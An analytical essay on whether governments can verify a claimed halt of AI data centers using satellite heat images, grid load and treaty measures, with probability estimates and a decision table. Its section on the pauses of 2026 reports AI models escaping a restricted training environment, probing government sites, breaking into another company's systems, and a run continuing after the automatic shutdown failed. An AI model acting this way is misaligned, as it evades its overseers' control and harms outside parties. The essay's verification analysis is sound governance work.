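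Starting every explanation at 20% is convenient but hard to defend. More suspicious analysts might start with 50% for a reduced AI service, 20% for AI at full scale and 10% for each of the other three, which gives a 30% chance that the halt is real. The February log would lower that to 22%. Two governments could therefore look at the same images, disagree more than the evidence warrants, and each feel confirmed. With open switches and an estimate under 30 MW, the suspicious analysts would put the chance of a real halt at 96%, close to the neutral analysts' 99%. I would treat a finding as weak if it depends heavily on the analysts' starting probabilities.

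### A decision table

In the table below, "no change" describes the site's power use and not the government's honesty.

| Findings | Judgement | What could still be true | What to observe next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and grid load both near zero; main lines open or taken down; generators cold; no fuel arriving | Powered down, high confidence | A small AI service on a minor line | The minor line's load; any sign of reconnection |
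| Heat and grid load both near zero; lines still connected | Load reduced, probably powered down | A few halls' worth of idle machines, or a small AI service | The switches; cooling units on several cold nights |
| Heat and grid load both well below normal | Load reduced, high confidence | Idle machines, a reduced AI service or a little other computing | Which halls are warm; whether the load follows customers' hours |
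| Heat and grid load both near normal | No change, high confidence | AI, other computing or a dummy load | Power readings at least twice a second; results from the declared work |
| Heat normal, but grid load well down | No change, moderate confidence | The site is generating its own power | Turbines, generators and fuel deliveries |
| Heat well down, but grid load normal | Cannot tell | Hidden heat, or a new customer nearby using the power | Rivers and neighbouring buildings; other large loads in the zone |
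| Too few clear images, and the site is small for its region | Cannot tell | Any of the five states | Images from nights as cold as those in the baseline |

The distribution of heat between halls can sometimes help distinguish idle machines from busy ones. In February, every hall had a few warm units, which fits idle machines throughout the site. If all the warm units had been at one hall and a sensor beside the power line had measured 55 MW, idling would have been a poor explanation, because an idle 50 MW hall would draw only about 13 to 17 MW by the proportions in the earlier 100 MW example. The machines in that hall would have had to be busy, though not necessarily with AI.

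### What the two sides could agree in advance

If the two governments had agreed to switch the servers off, the February log would have been evidence of a breach. The probability that the site was off was 10%, so the analysts would have been about 90% confident of a breach without any new observations.

Taking down the wires at the substation would help further. Suppose the analysts get a clear image every four days, and the operator needs a day to restore the wires and another to remove them. A secret run between two images could then last at most two days. With motorized switches, which close in seconds, it could last nearly four. But missing wires are only evidence of a halt from the day they were taken down. If the operator removed them on March 10, the analysts would still not know what the site had been doing in February.

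Promises not to interfere with satellite monitoring would also help. Wasil and colleagues suggest combining a non-interference clause, like those in nuclear treaties, with an exchange of data. For data centers, the sides could also promise not to alter roofs, cooling equipment or substations during a halt, and to give notice of urgent repairs. A new roof over a cooling yard would then be a breach, whatever its purpose.

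Scheduled tests would replace some of the assumed percentages with measured ones. A precedent is the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. On agreed nights, a data center's operator could run the site at full load, then idle, then with one hall busy, then off, while the rival observed by satellite. The rival would learn how many cooling units stay warm at each level, including when the site is off.

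A refusal to take part would also be informative. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear non-proliferation allows a presumption of guilt when a state will not cooperate with verification. Suppose 20% of honest operators would refuse to open their switches, perhaps because other customers need the site, and 80% of dishonest operators would refuse. A refusal after the February log would then lower the chance that the halt was real from 58% to about 25%. That would justify demanding an inspection but not much else, because there would still be a one-in-four chance of accusing an honest government.

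### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped some of their own work several times in 2026, which should have given outsiders a chance to try these methods. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. An internal research model had escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. The pause also covered running those models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

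No one seems to have published an attempt to confirm the pause from outside. Confirming it would have been difficult, because OpenAI had paused work on certain models and had not promised to shut down a site. It could have given the freed chips to customers or smaller projects, and had good reason to because the hardware is so expensive. The sites' heat and electricity use would then have stayed about the same.

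The pause might have gone unnoticed even if the chips had sat idle. If the paused work had been using half the power of a 300 MW site, idling its machines would have cut the site's load by about 105 MW. In a 5,000 MW zone with the same forecast errors as in the February case, 11 days of data would leave an error of about 91 MW, so the drop would be hard to tell from chance. Late September is also one of the harder times of year for this comparison. Landsat 8 and 9 would have passed over the site only once or twice in those 11 days.

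The regular rise and fall of power during training would have been a better signal. A sensor beside the power line, taking several readings a second, might have recorded a large training run stopping on September 20 and another starting on October 1. But at least some of the paused work was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* mentions it among the work OpenAI restarted. Attempting tasks is a form of inference, so the power probably rises and falls less regularly than in ordinary training. Nobody has published a test of the cadence tracker on reinforcement learning.

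Conflicting dates and late news also made the halt hard to verify. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, placed the decision to halt on September 25, five days after the start date that OpenAI later gave. Good power records from the right site might have shown which start date was correct, but outsiders did not have any. An observer who began collecting data when the news broke would have had no baseline from before the halt and only six days of the pause left. News that training had resumed came on October 23, about three weeks after the restart.

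Other pauses in 2026 would have been no easier to check. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs remained on hold, but smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. Fortune (2026) also reported that Anthropic paused some training around the beginning of September. Using the decision table, an outside analyst would probably have reached "no change" or "cannot tell" in every case, even if both companies did what they said.

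The September incident also shows that a company can be wrong about whether its own run has stopped. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the company had told a government during that time that the run had stopped, the government could have repeated the false claim in good faith.

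OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again, so there may be better opportunities to test analysts' estimates. For a useful test, the company would need to name a site beforehand, leave its machines idle or off for at least a few nights, and withhold its meter readings until analysts had published their estimates.

### How much doubt is acceptable?

Researchers disagree more about how much weight to give satellite evidence than about what satellites can see. Wasil and colleagues accept that no method is foolproof but hope that several together will work like slices of Swiss cheese, each covering the holes in the others. Heat and grid data do cover each other's gaps, but fans, steam and thermal images largely share the same ones. The number of methods is a poor guide to the strength of a verification scheme because of this overlap, and also because some tools are much stronger than others, as Wan,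 Miars and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Quantify*.

Baker and colleagues call supplements such as satellite images "less robust" than their six main layers, each of which is meant to verify compliance by itself once fully developed. The February log shows why remote images could not do that. The six-layer scheme is for computing on thousands of chips over several months, but a complete halt is stricter because it also bans a service running on a few dozen chips. If the two governments cared only about large-scale work, a site held below 30 MW would be much more reassuring.

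Scher and Thiergart expect that it would be difficult to infer what chips are doing from their power use against a determined state. They suggest that temporary access to the operator's code might help by supplying correctly labelled examples. They are more hopeful about inspections, which can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet. In the February case, one visit could settle whether idle machines were using the 60 MW, which more satellite images could not do.

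The Federation of American Scientists recommends including satellite images in future international agreements, mainly as an independent check on what companies and governments say. It acknowledges Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz's argument from late 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. Both positions can be right, because an image can show that a claim about a building is false without showing what is inside.

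The combined evidence does not determine how sure a government has to be. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The inspections were needed for underground tests, which seismographs could not always tell from earthquakes. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to tolerate, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

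The same judgement can be written as a threshold. Let D be the harm of accepting a false halt and R the harm of rejecting a real one. Accepting does less expected harm when

Probability that the halt is real > D ÷ (D + R)

If being deceived is nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting an honest halt, the threshold for accepting a claimed halt is 90%. The disconnected site passes at 99%, while the site under 30 MW with its lines still connected fails at 85%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and even the February log passes, at 58%. Better satellites can change the probability, but only a government can decide how bad each mistake is, which is what D and R measure.

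Daley also warns that detection has to come soon enough to be useful. By that standard, the February log was more useful than its final 58% suggests. The images of February 3 and 8 were already good evidence against AI running at full scale, probably the possibility a rival would fear most. A smaller service was still possible, but a government might be willing to wait a few weeks to find out.

A government can easily set the threshold for accepting a claimed halt too high. Panda and McKeon (2026) argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking, and that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political. Baker (2023) warns in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that verification problems could make AI agreements infeasible even where states agree on the rules. At the disconnected site, for example, the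 minor line can still carry 5 MW, enough for roughly 2,000 chips, so a government that insisted on ruling out every possible AI service would have to reject the claimed halt. It would also have to reject the claim at any other site that still had power, so its rival would gain nothing by taking down power lines.
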